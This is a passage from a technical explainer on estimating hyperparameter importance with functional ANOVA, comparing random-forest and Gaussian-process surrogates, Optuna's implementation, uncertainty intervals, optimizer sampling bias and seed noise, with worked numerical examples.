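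Real trees fit overlapping sets of runs, so their errors cancel only in part. Optuna's default settings let a tree keep splitting until each leaf contains a single run, so the tree reproduces the scores in its sample, including seed noise. Each sample contains about 63% of the distinct runs. As a rough estimate, suppose each tree predicts the score of the nearest run in its sample. Two trees then use the same run for a given configuration with a probability of 46%, so averaging many trees reduces the noise variance to 46% of its value in a single tree. If the noise in a single tree has a quarter of the variance of the real effects, it makes up 20% of the variance in that tree and about 10% in the forest. Real trees also differ in where they split, so averaging probably cancels more noise than this.

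Most of the noise is counted as interaction, because a single hyperparameter's marginal averages over many leaves. If two hyperparameters have true shares of 70% and 30% and don't interact, the averaged shares in this example would be roughly 56% and 24%, with a spurious 20% for the interaction. A large interaction share from a forest with deep trees may be partly seed noise. Requiring several runs in each leaf reduces this noise but makes the boxes coarser.

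Plots of the marginals don't have this defect because Hutter and colleagues average the marginals across trees before plotting them. In the two-tree example, the plot for batch size would be flat even though its share is 50%. A large share next to a nearly flat curve therefore suggests noise in the trees.

One can also decompose the average prediction itself. Horiguchi, Pratola and Santner (2020), in *Assessing variable activity for Bayesian regression trees*, derive an exact formula for models that add up many trees. It covers a random forest too, once each leaf's prediction is divided by the number of trees. For a single hyperparameter, the variance of the main effect is

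V = Σₖ Σₗ dₖ dₗ (pₖₗ − pₖ pₗ)

where both sums run over every leaf of every tree. Here dₖ is a leaf's prediction times the fraction of the other hyperparameters' domain that its box covers, pₖ is the fraction of the hyperparameter's own range that the box covers, and pₖₗ is the fraction that both boxes cover. For the three-leaf tree the formula gives 2, as before. With several trees it includes pairs of leaves from different trees, and those pairs are what allow opposite errors to cancel.

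This takes more computation because there are so many pairs of leaves. A forest of 64 trees has 41 million pairs if each tree has 100 leaves, and 4.1 billion if each has 1,000. Sampling takes less computation because the design with N(n + 2) evaluations described earlier needs only the forest's predictions.

Horiguchi and colleagues also warn against measuring importance by counting how often the trees split on each input, a popular shortcut. They fitted Bayesian trees to (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₃ − 0.5). The main effect of x₃ accounts for 75% of this function's variance, yet the trees split more often on each of x₁ and x₂ than on x₃.

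### The spread between trees

Hutter and colleagues calculate both the average share and its standard deviation across trees. Each tree is trained on its own random sample of the same runs, and the standard deviation measures how much the share varies from tree to tree. When it is large, the reason is often that a few runs determine the early splits.

The standard deviation across trees measures how much the importance varies from one tree to another. It isn't an error bar on the forest's average importance, and adding trees doesn't make it smaller. Dividing it by the square root of the number of trees gives roughly how far the average would move if someone fitted another forest to the same runs. With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and 64 trees, that is 1.25 points. A new set of runs could move the average much further.

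The spread across trees also leaves out errors that all the trees have in common. If none of them captures a pure interaction, their estimates of its share are all near zero and vary very little, even though they are wrong. The spread also misses common errors in regions without any runs, where every tree extends a prediction from elsewhere.

### The original package and Optuna's version

Hutter and colleagues' package, *fANOVA*, relies on a forest library called pyrfr, which is partly written in C++. Optuna replaced this with the forests in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, and wrote the rest in Python. Both follow the 2014 algorithm, but they return different things:

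| | *fANOVA* | Optuna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interactions | pairs and triples | none |
| Spread between trees | returned | calculated, then discarded |
| Sum of the importances | not fixed | 100% by default |
| Unordered hyperparameter | one input with several values | one yes-or-no input per choice |

AutoML's *Quick Start* describes functions in the original package that list the most important pairs of hyperparameters and plot their joint marginals. The package also lets users supply the search space and set the number of trees and the minimum number of runs needed for a split. According to the documentation of an earlier version of Optuna, its public interface doesn't support pairs or higher-order interactions, and the code in the later version calculates only main effects.

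Optuna then rescales the main effects so that they add up to 100%. For the three-leaf tree, the shares of 40% and 20% become 67% and 33%, and the 40% interaction is not reported. When two hyperparameters matter almost entirely through their interaction, rescaling inflates their tiny main effects, which may be only noise, until they add up to 100%. If both main effects are exactly zero, Optuna reports 50% for each. Users can turn off rescaling with the option *normalize=False*. With the functional ANOVA evaluator, the remainder up to 100% is then the share of the interactions, including any noise that the trees have fitted.

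The variance shares also depend on how unordered choices are encoded. Optuna turns a hyperparameter with ten choices into ten yes-or-no inputs and averages over all their combinations, including impossible ones with several active choices or none. A choice that a tree separates with one split therefore gets half the weight instead of a tenth. For example, if one of the ten choices raises the loss by 1, and a second hyperparameter with two equally likely values separately changes the loss by 0.5, the correct shares are 59% and 41%. A tree that makes only these two splits gives 80% and 20% in Optuna.

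Optuna's functional ANOVA also leaves out every hyperparameter that is missing from at least one completed run, which excludes all conditional hyperparameters. This is one reason version 5.0 changed the default to PED-ANOVA, which can handle them, according to Optuna's release note.

The word "total" can mislead users of the original package and related packages. AI4Water, a Python toolkit that adapts the package's code, calculates an "individual importance" and a "total importance" for each set of hyperparameters. The total importance is the variance of the set's joint marginal as a fraction of the overall variance. For a pair, this is the sum of the two main-effect shares and their interaction share. For a single hyperparameter, it is only the main-effect share. In the three-leaf tree, the learning rate therefore has a total importance of 40%, whereas its total Sobol' index is 80%.

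Default settings differ too. Optuna grows 64 trees, while DeepCAVE, a later tool from the group behind *fANOVA*, grows ten, according to AutoML's *deepcave.evaluators.epm.fanova_forest*. With ten trees, the averaged shares depend more on the forest's random seed, so it's worth refitting with a few seeds before interpreting a small difference between two hyperparameters.

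## Computing variance shares from a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process predicts with a weighted sum of kernel values, one for each run, instead of with tree leaves. For common kernels, the averages of this sum over the other hyperparameters have short formulas. The Gaussian process also gives a probability distribution over the functions that could have produced the runs, so each variance share can have an interval.

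### The posterior mean and variance

Before any runs, the model treats the performance function as random, with a joint normal distribution for the performance at any set of configurations. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the performance at x and at x′. Do, Ajenifuja and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Gaussian Processes*, use the squared exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−½ Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²/lⱼ²)

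Here lⱼ is the length-scale of hyperparameter j, and s² is the output variance, which sets how widely performance ranges. Each observed score equals the performance at that configuration plus independent noise with variance σ². For training runs, this is the seed noise. Given n runs, the performance at any configuration x has a normal distribution with this mean and variance:

- m(x) = k(x)ᵀ C⁻¹ y
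- v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ C⁻¹ k(x)

The symbols are:

- y is the column of n observed scores, usually after subtracting their average.
- k(x) is the column of n kernel values between x and each run.
- C is K + σ²I, where K holds the kernel values between every pair of runs and I is the identity matrix, so the noise variance is added along the diagonal.
- ᵀ turns a column into a row, and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C.

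These are the posterior mean and variance. The first term of v(x) is the variance before any runs, and the second is how much the runs reduce it. Replacing k(x, x) with k(x, x′) and the last k(x) with k(x′) gives the posterior covariance c(x, x′) between two configurations. Without noise, the mean passes through every observed score. Software usually picks the length-scales and the two variances that make the observed scores most probable.

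Take the earlier case in which training fails only when the learning rate is high and the warmup short, but let the loss be 4 after a failure and 0 otherwise. The two main effects and the interaction then each have a variance of 1. Suppose we train each of the four configurations once and happen to get exactly these losses. Let the prior mean be 1 and the noise variance 1.6, and let the kernel be 16 for a configuration with itself, 8 for two that differ in one setting and 4 for two that differ in both. The posterior mean is then 0.29 at the failing configuration's two neighbours and −0.05 at the opposite corner. At the failing configuration it is 3.48, less than the observed 4, because the model treats part of the high loss as noise. The variance at each configuration falls from 16 to 1.37.

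### Marginals in closed form

Let α be the column C⁻¹y. The posterior mean is then a sum over runs, m(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ). The squared exponential kernel is s² times a product of factors, one per hyperparameter, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Averaging over one hyperparameter changes only its own factor, so the marginal comes from replacing that factor with its integral. If the range runs from 0 to 1, and a run has the value b for this hyperparameter, the integral is

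∫ exp(−(t − b)²/2l²) dt = l √(π/2) [erf((1 − b)/(l√2)) + erf(b/(l√2))]

where erf is the error function, which most numerical software includes. With a length-scale of 0.3, the integral is 0.68 for a run in the middle of the range and 0.38 for one at the edge, where half of the run's neighbourhood lies outside the search space.

The learning rate's marginal keeps the learning-rate factor and replaces all the others. The variance of its main effect is

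V = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢ dⱼ (qᵢⱼ − qᵢ qⱼ)

where both sums run over all the runs. Here dᵢ is αᵢ times s² and the integrals for the other hyperparameters, qᵢ is the integral of run i's learning-rate factor, and qᵢⱼ is the integral of the product of the factors for runs i and j. Horiguchi and colleagues' formula for sums of trees has the same form, with leaves in place of runs. A thousand runs make only a million pairs, far fewer than the leaves of a typical forest. For an interaction, one keeps the factors of both hyperparameters, calculates the variance of the joint marginal and subtracts the two main-effect variances.

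This shortcut requires a product kernel and independent hyperparameters. *Calculations of Sobol Indices for the Gaussian Process Metamodel* (Marrel, Iooss and colleagues, 2008) uses a family of product kernels that includes the squared exponential. When a kernel in this family has integrals with no closed form, the method needs only one-dimensional numerical integrals for the posterior mean, and two-dimensional ones if it also includes the posterior uncertainty.

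### The mean function and the possible functions

The simplest estimate, called the plug-in estimate, uses the variance shares of the posterior mean. But the posterior mean averages many possible functions and is usually flatter than they are. Suppose the runs provide little information about weight decay, and the loss rises with weight decay in half of the possible functions and falls by the same amount in the other half. The posterior mean is then flat in weight decay, so the plug-in share is zero even though weight decay affects the loss in every function.

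To see how much variance the plug-in estimate omits, write a possible function as g = m + e, where e is a random deviation with mean zero and covariance c. The variance V_U of any main effect or interaction is an average of squares. Expanding the square gives V_U(m), V_U(e) and a cross term, which averages to zero over the posterior because e has mean zero. Hence

E[V_U(g)] = V_U(m) + E[V_U(e)]

The last term is never negative, so the plug-in variance never exceeds the expected variance. For a main effect, averaging c(x, x′) over all the other hyperparameters at both configurations gives the posterior covariance of the marginal. The last term is then the average of this covariance when the two values of the remaining hyperparameter are equal, minus its average over all pairs of values. In their 2016 chapter, Le Gratiet and colleagues note that the marginal is also a Gaussian process, so the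 same covariance gives an error band for a plot of the marginal.

For the four training runs, the variances are:

| | True | Posterior mean | Added by uncertainty | Expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 1.13 |
| Warmup | 1 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 1.13 |
| Interaction | 1 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Total | 3 | 2.07 | 0.99 | 3.06 |

The plug-in estimate omits about a third of the expected variance. The shares change much less, because the missing variance belongs in both the numerator and the denominator. The interaction's share is 25% when computed from the posterior mean and 26% when computed from the expected variances, but the true share is 33%. Including the uncertainty doesn't correct this underestimate, because the kernel makes large interactions less likely than large main effects.

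### Intervals for the shares

Marrel and colleagues compared the plug-in shares with the expected V_U divided by the expected total variance. They used mathematical test functions with known shares and fitted each surrogate to a Latin hypercube sample, a set of configurations spread evenly along every input. They repeated this 100 times for each sample size.

On a function with five inputs, the shares based on the whole posterior were closer to the true values on average than the plug-in shares, mainly for the most important input. They also varied less between samples, particularly when the surrogate explained less than 80% of the variance at test points. On a second function, with three inputs, the two methods had similar averages, and the whole-posterior shares again varied less. The two methods agreed on this function when the surrogate was accurate, and the plug-in shares are easier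 to compute.

The posterior also yields intervals. Marrel and colleagues build them as follows:

1. Calculate the mean and covariance of a hyperparameter's marginal on a grid of values.
2. Draw a random marginal from this normal distribution.
3. Calculate its variance along the grid and divide by the expected total variance.
4. Repeat many times and take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results as a 90% interval.

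They tested the intervals on the five-input function with samples of 20 to 50 runs:

| True share | Average estimate | Intervals containing the true share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 71.6% | 73.4% | 94% |
| 17.9% | 15.7% | 94% |
| 2.4% | 2.4% | 58% |
| 0.7% | 1.6% | 89% |
| 0.01% | 1.6% | 7% |

The intervals work for large shares but not for the smallest ones. Every input in the kernel adds some posterior uncertainty, and a randomly drawn marginal is never perfectly flat, so the interval always lies above zero. An interval from 0.5% to 3% is therefore not evidence that a hyperparameter has any effect. Removing irrelevant inputs from the kernel before calculating the shares avoids this problem, if the right inputs are removed. For the larger shares, Marrel and colleagues consider the intervals useful once the surrogate explains more than 60% of the variance at test points.

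### Surrogate error and Monte Carlo error

Le Gratiet, Cannamela and Iooss (2018), in *A Bayesian approach for global sensitivity analysis of (multi-fidelity) computer codes*, object that dividing a main effect's expected variance by the expected total variance doesn't give its expected share. Suppose two functions are equally likely, and a main effect has a variance of 1 in both, while the total variance is 2 in one and 10 in the other. The effect's shares are 50% and 10%, so its expected share is 30%, but the ratio of the expected variances is 1/6, or about 17%.

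In their tests on the three-input function, when the surrogate was poor, this ratio seemed systematically too low for the inputs that mattered. The plug-in estimate did as well as their own, which averages the shares of many possible functions. It is unclear from these results and those of Marrel and colleagues whether using the whole posterior improves the estimate, so the stronger reason to use it is that it gives an interval.

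One method draws entire functions from the Gaussian process posterior and estimates each function's variance shares by Monte Carlo, using its values at randomly chosen configurations. The configurations come in pairs that have the same value for one hyperparameter and independent random values for all the others. The function's values at the two configurations covary only through the main effect of the shared hyperparameter, so their covariance equals the variance of that main effect.

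This estimate has surrogate error, because the surrogate may be wrong, and Monte Carlo error, because the random pairs may be unrepresentative. To separate the two, Le Gratiet, Cannamela and Iooss resample the pairs many times and calculate the share for every combination of drawn function and resample. The variation between functions on the same resample measures the surrogate error, and the variation between resamples for the same function measures the Monte Carlo error. Reducing the surrogate error takes more training runs, while reducing the Monte Carlo error takes only more predictions. They advise adding pairs until the Monte Carlo error no longer dominates. With 10,000 pairs, the two errors were equal at about 75, 100 and 150 training runs for the three inputs. Small shares need more pairs, and for an input with a share of zero, the number of pairs needed soon became impractical.

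Le Gratiet, Cannamela and Iooss also checked how often their 95% intervals contained the true share, using 200 samples for each number of runs. The intervals contained it about 95% of the time for two inputs but less often for the third, perhaps because the surrogate fitted that input's effect poorly. They conclude that the method is valid only if the posterior variance represents the surrogate's actual error, which depends on the kernel. The intervals can also be too narrow because they are computed as if the fitted length-scales were known.

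An interval based on resampling alone can be badly misleading because it ignores the surrogate's error. Le Gratiet (2018), in *Asymptotic normality of a Sobol index estimator in Gaussian process regression framework*, proves that this error becomes negligible beside the Monte Carlo error when the surrogate's mean squared error shrinks faster than one over the number of predictions. Increasing the predictions from 10,000 to a million without new training runs makes the resampling interval ten times narrower without making the surrogate more accurate.

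### Drawing functions from the posterior

Drawing a possible function directly at many configurations requires factorizing their covariance matrix, and doubling the number of configurations multiplies the work by eight. Do and colleagues describe a cheaper method, pathwise conditioning. It first draws a function h from the distribution that the kernel implies before any runs, approximated by a sum of a few thousand random cosine waves. It then corrects h using the observed scores:

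g(x) = h(x) + k(x)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − h − ε)

In the bracket, h is the column of the function's values at the runs, and ε is a column of simulated noise. The corrected function g is a draw from the posterior distribution, apart from the error of the cosine approximation. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of configurations where g is evaluated. A simpler method, which fits the cosine waves directly to the scores, became less accurate away from the runs as the number of runs grew.

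Their algorithm for variance shares applies the sampling design described earlier to one posterior function after another:

1. Draw two random tables of configurations, A and B, with N rows each.
2. For every hyperparameter, make a copy of A in which that hyperparameter's column comes from B.
3. Draw a function from the posterior and evaluate it at all these configurations.
4. Estimate the main-effect and total shares from these values. For a total share, take half the average squared difference between A and the copy in which only that hyperparameter has changed, and divide by the total variance.
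5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for several hundred functions and report the median and the interquartile range of each share.

Do and colleagues tested the algorithm on the same three-input function, in which one input has a main-effect share of zero and a total share of 24%. The median estimates of both kinds of share converged to the exact values as the number of runs rose from 50 to 300. For a simulation of a metal truss with 15 inputs, the estimates from about 200 runs were close to those computed from the simulation itself.

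Estimates of very small shares remained unreliable. With 600 runs, the estimates for the cross-section of one bar were 0.13% for the main effect and 0.01% for the total, even though the total share includes the main effect and so can't be smaller. A total below the main effect is an easy sign that N is too small to estimate shares this small.

Both tests used functions without random noise, and Do and colleagues set the noise to a tiny value, but training runs are noisier. The formulas also assume the same noise variance everywhere, but learning rates close to the point where training fails probably produce more variable results than low ones. Repeating some configurations gives an estimate of the noise. Averaging r runs of a configuration divides its noise variance by r but leaves fewer runs for new configurations. In Le Gratiet's analysis, once there are very many different configurations,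 accuracy depends on the total number of runs, not on how they are divided among configurations.

### Adding cheap runs

Cheaper, less accurate runs can also help. Le Gratiet, Cannamela and Iooss studied a pressure tank with eight uncertain inputs. They had 20 runs of a detailed simulation, which took about a minute each, and 100 of a simple formula that treats the tank as a plain sphere without its steel cap. Their surrogate has the form

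detailed(x) = ρ · simple(x) + δ(x)

where ρ is a fitted constant, and the simple result and the difference δ each have their own Gaussian process. It explained 86% of the variance at 7,000 test configurations, despite having only 20 detailed runs.

The thickness of the cap has no effect in the simple formula, but it had the second-largest main-effect share in the detailed simulation. Its interval was also the widest, because the 100 runs of the simple formula contained no information about it. For hyperparameters, short training runs could replace the simple formula. They would narrow the intervals for settings that matter from the start of training, but not for settings whose effects appear only late.

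### Why a length-scale is not a variance share

A fitted length-scale is available without any decomposition, and Bergstra and Bengio used short ones as a sign of importance. But a length-scale describes how quickly performance changes along a hyperparameter relative to the output variance, while the variance share depends on how much performance changes in total.

Suppose the loss is 3x₁ + 0.3 sin(6πx₂), with both hyperparameters running from 0 to 1. Increasing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the loss steadily by 3, while x₂ makes it oscillate three times with an amplitude of 0.3. Their variance shares are 94% and 6%. A Gaussian process needs a short length-scale to fit the oscillations in x₂, but a long one is enough for the straight line in x₁. Ranking the hyperparameters from shortest to longest length-scale would therefore put x₂ first, even though it accounts for only 6% of the variance.

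Lengthening one length-scale with everything else fixed flattens the hyperparameter's effect, but the output variance is also fitted and can compensate. Before any runs are observed, a kernel with a length-scale of 1 and an s of 1 implies a typical difference of 0.89 between the two ends of the range. With a length-scale of 10 and an s of 10, the typical difference is 1.00. The second kernel allows just as large an effect but makes it almost perfectly linear.

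In the pressure tank example, cap thickness and shell stiffness both have a length-scale of 1.93 for δ, on ranges scaled to 1, if the fitted length-scales follow the order in which the paper lists the inputs. Yet cap thickness was the second most important input, and shell stiffness was negligible. A length-scale also combines main effects and interactions in a single number. Computing the variance shares requires no further training, so there is little reason to rely on the length-scales alone.

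### Large logs and awkward search spaces

Inverting C takes time proportional to the cube of the number of runs, so the largest Auto-WEKA logs would take about 2,100 times as long as 1,000 runs. Do and colleagues say inversion becomes slow at a few thousand runs, and they point to approximations such as inducing points, a smaller set of configurations that stands in for the full data.

Unordered choices need their own kernel factor. A simple one equals 1 when two choices are the same and a fitted number r when they differ. Its average over q equally weighted choices is (1 + (q − 1)r)/q, so the marginals are still easy to compute. But this factor treats every pair of different choices as equally similar, and a tree-based model doesn't have this restriction. Giving each pair its own similarity is more flexible but takes more runs to fit.

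Conditional hyperparameters are harder to handle because there is no obvious distance between a network whose third layer has 64 units and one with no third layer. Filling in an arbitrary default for the missing value makes some networks look similar for no good reason. The averages also include hyperparameter combinations that don't correspond to any real network.

### Forests and Gaussian processes on the same runs

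On the four training runs in the first example, a tree can split on the learning rate and then on the warmup. With one run per leaf, it reproduces all four losses and so finds the correct shares, a third each for the learning rate, the warmup and their interaction. The Gaussian process gives the interaction only 25%. The tree does better here because the losses contain no noise, which it would also reproduce.

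The Gaussian process handles pure interactions better than greedy trees, which tend to miss them, because its fit doesn't depend on finding a main effect first. Suppose the loss is 4 when the two settings match and 0 when they don't. With the same kernel, the posterior mean is a flatter version of this pattern, and the plug-in share of the interaction is 100%, which is the correct value.

Marrel and colleagues compared a Gaussian process not with a random forest but with boosted trees, which add up many trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They used 300 runs of a simulation of radioactive strontium in groundwater. The simulation has 20 inputs, of which their selection procedure kept three for the Gaussian process:

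| Input | Boosted trees | Posterior mean | Whole posterior | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorption (how strongly the soil binds strontium) | 90% | 76% | 69% | 56–83% |
| Water infiltration | 3% | 15% | 13% | 10–17% |
| Soil permeability | 3% | 8% | 8% | 5–11% |

Both surrogates give sorption by far the largest share, but all three shares from the boosted trees lie outside the Gaussian process's intervals. This alone doesn't show which surrogate is right, because the intervals are reliable only if the kernel suits the function. Cross-validation is better evidence, and there the Gaussian process explained 92% of the variance, compared with 83% for the boosted trees. With a few hundred runs and mostly numerical hyperparameters, it takes little extra work to fit both a forest and a Gaussian process and compare them in the same way. If their shares differ by more than the intervals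 allow, at least one surrogate represents the function inaccurately, even if its intervals are narrow.

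## How the choice of runs and random seeds affects the surrogate

Two surrogates fitted to the same runs can agree and still both be wrong. Both must estimate performance for hyperparameter settings that were never run, and both can fit chance differences between seeds as if they were effects of the hyperparameters.

### Random and space-filling designs

Uniform random sampling gives every part of the search space the same chance of a run. Functional ANOVA weights the space in the same way, so held-out random runs are a fair test of the surrogate. But random samples leave gaps. If the space is split into 100 equal cells, 100 random configurations will miss about 37 of them.

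Space-filling designs spread the runs more evenly. *Robust designs for Gaussian process emulation of computer experiments* (2025) describes two kinds. A minimax design minimizes the largest distance from any configuration to its nearest run, and a maximin design maximizes the smallest distance between two runs. According to *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs* (2022), maximin designs tend to put runs on or near the edges of the space, and many runs can end up with similar values of a single hyperparameter. This wastes runs when the goal is to measure main effects. A Latin hypercube spreads out the values of each hyperparameter by dividing its range into as many intervals as there are runs and putting one run in each. In 1995 Morris and Mitchell combined the maximin and Latin hypercube approaches by searching for maximin designs among Latin hypercubes.

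Zhang and Cole (2018), in *Distance-distributed design for Gaussian process surrogates*, found that purely random designs often beat space-filling ones, which spread runs evenly, when the Gaussian process's length-scales have to be estimated from the same runs. A plausible reason is that estimating a length-scale takes pairs of runs at many distances, including short ones, which space-filling designs avoid. Results from optimization are mixed. The optimizer in *KSOS-BO* (2026) did better with a Sobol' sequence, a standard space-filling design, on four test functions and better with uniform sampling on two.

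Neither kind of design uses the scores to choose configurations, which is useful for importance analysis. Google's *Quasi-random search*, a guide to tuning with evenly spread points, notes that engineers can change the tuning objective afterwards without rerunning anything. An optimizer's runs instead cluster around configurations that did well on the metric it was optimizing.

### Runs from an optimizer

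If an optimizer puts 180 of its 200 runs in the best tenth of the search space, the surrogate has only 20 runs from which to learn the other 90% of the space. That region gets 90% of the weight in the decomposition.

The earlier table of six losses shows how an optimizer's choice of runs can make the surrogate's predictions wrong. Suppose the optimizer tries both batch sizes at the low and middle learning rates. At the high rate, it gets a loss of 10 with the small batch and never tries the large batch, which would give a loss of 4. A tree that splits off the high learning rate predicts 10 there for both batch sizes. A surrogate that falls back on the average observed loss, as a Gaussian process typically does far from its runs, predicts 5.2 for the untried setting.

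| | True shares | Tree | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | 47% | 100% | 65% |
| Batch size | 18% | 0% | 12% |
| Interaction | 35% | 0% | 23% |

Both surrogates fit all five runs exactly, and the differences come entirely from how they fill the empty cell.

Testing the surrogate on held-out runs from the optimizer would hardly reveal such a problem. Suppose the surrogate's mean squared error is 0.01 in the well-explored tenth of the space and 1 everywhere else. The average error would be about 0.11 on held-out runs from the 200-run log, but 0.90 over the whole space. A small set of extra runs at uniformly random configurations would give a much better check.

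### How far the marginals can be off

Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) studied this bias in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots*. A partial dependence plot shows a surrogate's marginal, usually estimated by averaging predictions over random values of the other hyperparameters.

Their first experiment used the Styblinski-Tang function with three, five and eight inputs. This function is a sum of identical one-input terms, so the true marginal is the same for every input and there are no interactions. They ran Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process for 80, 150 and 250 evaluations respectively, and repeated everything 30 times. A constant τ set how strongly the optimizer favoured uncertain configurations. The optimizer mostly stayed near good results with τ = 0.1, explored widely with τ = 5, and was in between with τ = 1.

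One study measured sampling bias by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is near zero when the runs look like a uniform sample. It was between 0.11 and 0.18 for the least biased runs and between 0.53 and 0.56 for the most biased. With less bias, the surrogate's marginals had narrower confidence bands, and the true marginal was more probable under the estimated curve and band.

The second experiment used neural networks with seven hyperparameters on 35 classification tasks. For each task, Moosbauer and colleagues fitted a random forest to the results of 2,000 random configurations. They used its predictions in place of real training, so that the optimizer could evaluate any configuration and they could calculate a "true" marginal. They then ran the optimizer 30 times per task, with 200 evaluations per run, and examined the final Gaussian process.

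In one run, on the data set *shuttle*, the surrogate's marginal showed the network's error rising with the maximum number of units per layer, when the error in fact fell. An engineer who trusted the plot would have chosen narrower layers. This is a single example, chosen for illustration, and the "true" curve used for comparison is also the marginal of a random forest, though one fitted to ten times as many runs, spread over the whole space.

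### Confidence bands and sub-regions

The confidence band on the *shuttle* plot was wide enough to warn against reading it. To calculate a band at one value u of a hyperparameter, Moosbauer and colleagues combine u with n random settings of the other hyperparameters and average the Gaussian process's posterior variance v over these configurations:

s²(u) = (1/n) Σᵢ v(u, zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the i-th random setting, and the 95% band is the marginal plus or minus 1.96 s(u). The exact posterior variance of the marginal also includes the covariances between configurations, which this formula omits. The exact variance is never larger than the formula's value, because errors at different configurations partly cancel in an average. For two configurations with independent errors of variance 1, the exact variance is 0.5, while the formula gives 1. Moosbauer and colleagues write that the formula is less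 sensitive to a badly chosen kernel, but their table for that test suggests the opposite.

A band over the whole search space mixes well-explored and barely explored regions, so they also split the space:

1. Pick the hyperparameter to be plotted, and draw 1,000 random settings of the others.
2. For each setting, trace how the posterior variance changes along the chosen hyperparameter.
3. Split the settings on one of the other hyperparameters, so that the variance curves within each group are as similar as possible.
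4. Split the groups again in the same way, then plot the marginal for the group that contains the best configuration found.

On the synthetic function, three splits reduced the mean band width by these amounts:

| Inputs | Low bias | Medium bias | High bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 14% | 37% | 35% |
| 5 | 15% | 37% | 33% |
| 8 | 10% | 23% | 20% |

For the neural networks, six splits reduced the mean band width by 30 to 52%, depending on the hyperparameter, and by 51 to 62% at the best configuration. Some narrowing is expected because the optimizer put many of its runs in the chosen sub-region. The improved fit to the true marginal is more informative. Negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the true curve is under the estimate, improved by 12 to 25% on average. These gains varied a lot between data sets, and three splits made the fit slightly worse on the synthetic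 function with three or five inputs and high bias.

The whole-space marginal is a weighted average of the sub-regions' marginals, so splitting does not improve it. Variance shares calculated within a sub-region describe only that sub-region and can rank the hyperparameters differently, as narrowing a range did earlier. Moosbauer and colleagues state that their method explains the surrogate, and that how well it describes the true effects depends on the surrogate's quality. They leave how to check that quality to future work.

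### Adding exploratory runs

*Improving Accuracy of Interpretability Measures in Hyperparameter Optimization via Bayesian Algorithm Execution* (Moosbauer, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary Bayesian optimization with random search on five synthetic functions. After a quarter of the evaluations, the marginal estimated from the Bayesian optimization runs had 18% more error than the one estimated from the random search runs. By the end, it had 67% more.

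One remedy alternates between runs that try to improve on the best score so far and runs that use the configuration expected to give the most information about the marginal. At the end, the error in the estimated marginal was only 3% higher than with random search. The best configuration's shortfall from the optimum was about four times that of ordinary Bayesian optimization, compared with about 950 times for random search.

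For neural networks, the bias was milder. Across 15 data sets, ordinary Bayesian optimization gave marginals with 16% more error than random search. The mixed strategy reached the desired precision in about half as many evaluations as ordinary optimization, and its final models were nearly as good, with a balanced error of 19.9% compared with 19.4%. The bias may be worse in real logs, because the experimenters set the Gaussian process's length-scales in advance from 200 random configurations, whereas an optimizer normally has to estimate them from its own clustered runs.

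A simpler approach is to choose the configuration at random in every second run. Moosbauer and colleagues ranked 17 methods, giving equal weight to the accuracy of the marginal and the quality of the best configuration. This approach came fourth, ordinary Bayesian optimization twelfth and pure random search fourteenth. Alternating in this way is probably the easiest precaution for anyone who plans to reuse a log for importance analysis.

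Some studies still measure importance from trials chosen by adaptive optimizers. In *Selecting Hyperparameters for Tree-Boosting*, Koster and Sigrist (2026) pooled the trials of several search methods on 59 data sets and fitted a model to them to measure importance. They warn that adaptive optimizers chose many of these trials, so the results describe the configurations explored in their benchmark and not the whole search space. Pooling more adaptively chosen trials wouldn't fix this, because they would also cluster in the regions the optimizers favour.

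For runs from Bayesian optimization, Watanabe and colleagues advise comparing the good configurations with all the configurations the optimizer tried instead of with a uniform distribution. A high value then means that the search concentrated on that hyperparameter, not that the hyperparameter explains a large share of the variance across the space.

### Seed noise

Even a perfectly uniform sample contains seed noise. Let f(x) be the average score at configuration x over all seeds, and σ²(x) the variance of the scores there. For single runs at random configurations,

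variance of observed scores = variance of f(x) + average of σ²(x)

The first term is the variance between configurations and the second is the average variance within them. A score's distance from the overall mean is (score − f(x)) + (f(x) − f₀). When we square this and average over all scores, the cross term is zero because the first bracket averages to zero at every configuration, so the two terms add up to the total variance.

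Functional ANOVA is meant to divide only the variance between configurations, but observed results also vary with the random seed. This seed noise limits how well a surrogate can predict held-out runs. If it makes up 20% of the observed variance, a perfect surrogate would explain only 80% of the variance among single held-out runs.

With one run per configuration, seed noise looks just like an interaction. Suppose two hyperparameters have two values each, and their effects on the average loss simply add up. Each run's loss is 1 above or below the average for its configuration, at random:

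| Configuration | True average | First run | Second run | Mean of both runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both low | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the first high | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second high | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both high | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

Each hyperparameter truly accounts for 50% of the variance, and their interaction accounts for none. An analysis of only the first run of each configuration attributes a third of the variance to each hyperparameter and a third to their interaction. A noise-free function with a real interaction could have produced the same four losses, so no analysis of those runs alone can determine whether the interaction is real or due to noise.

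The same is true of larger grids, where the highest-order interaction absorbs whatever the lower-order effects don't explain. In a random sample of distinct configurations, a complicated enough interaction can fit any set of scores. A Gaussian process can estimate noise from one run per configuration, but only by assuming that real effects are smoother than noise.

Repeated runs separate the two without that assumption. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the scores of two runs with the same configuration and independent seeds, f(x) cancels in their difference, and the average of (Y₁ − Y₂)² is 2σ²(x). Half the mean squared difference estimates the noise variance. In the table the differences are 2, 0, 0 and 2, so the mean squared difference is 2 and the estimate is 1, which is the true noise variance. Averaging the two runs reduces the interaction's share from 33% to 11%. The averages still have a noise variance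 of 0.5, and a quarter of that, 0.125, ends up in each of the three variances. Subtracting 0.125 from each leaves shares of 47%, 47% and 7%.

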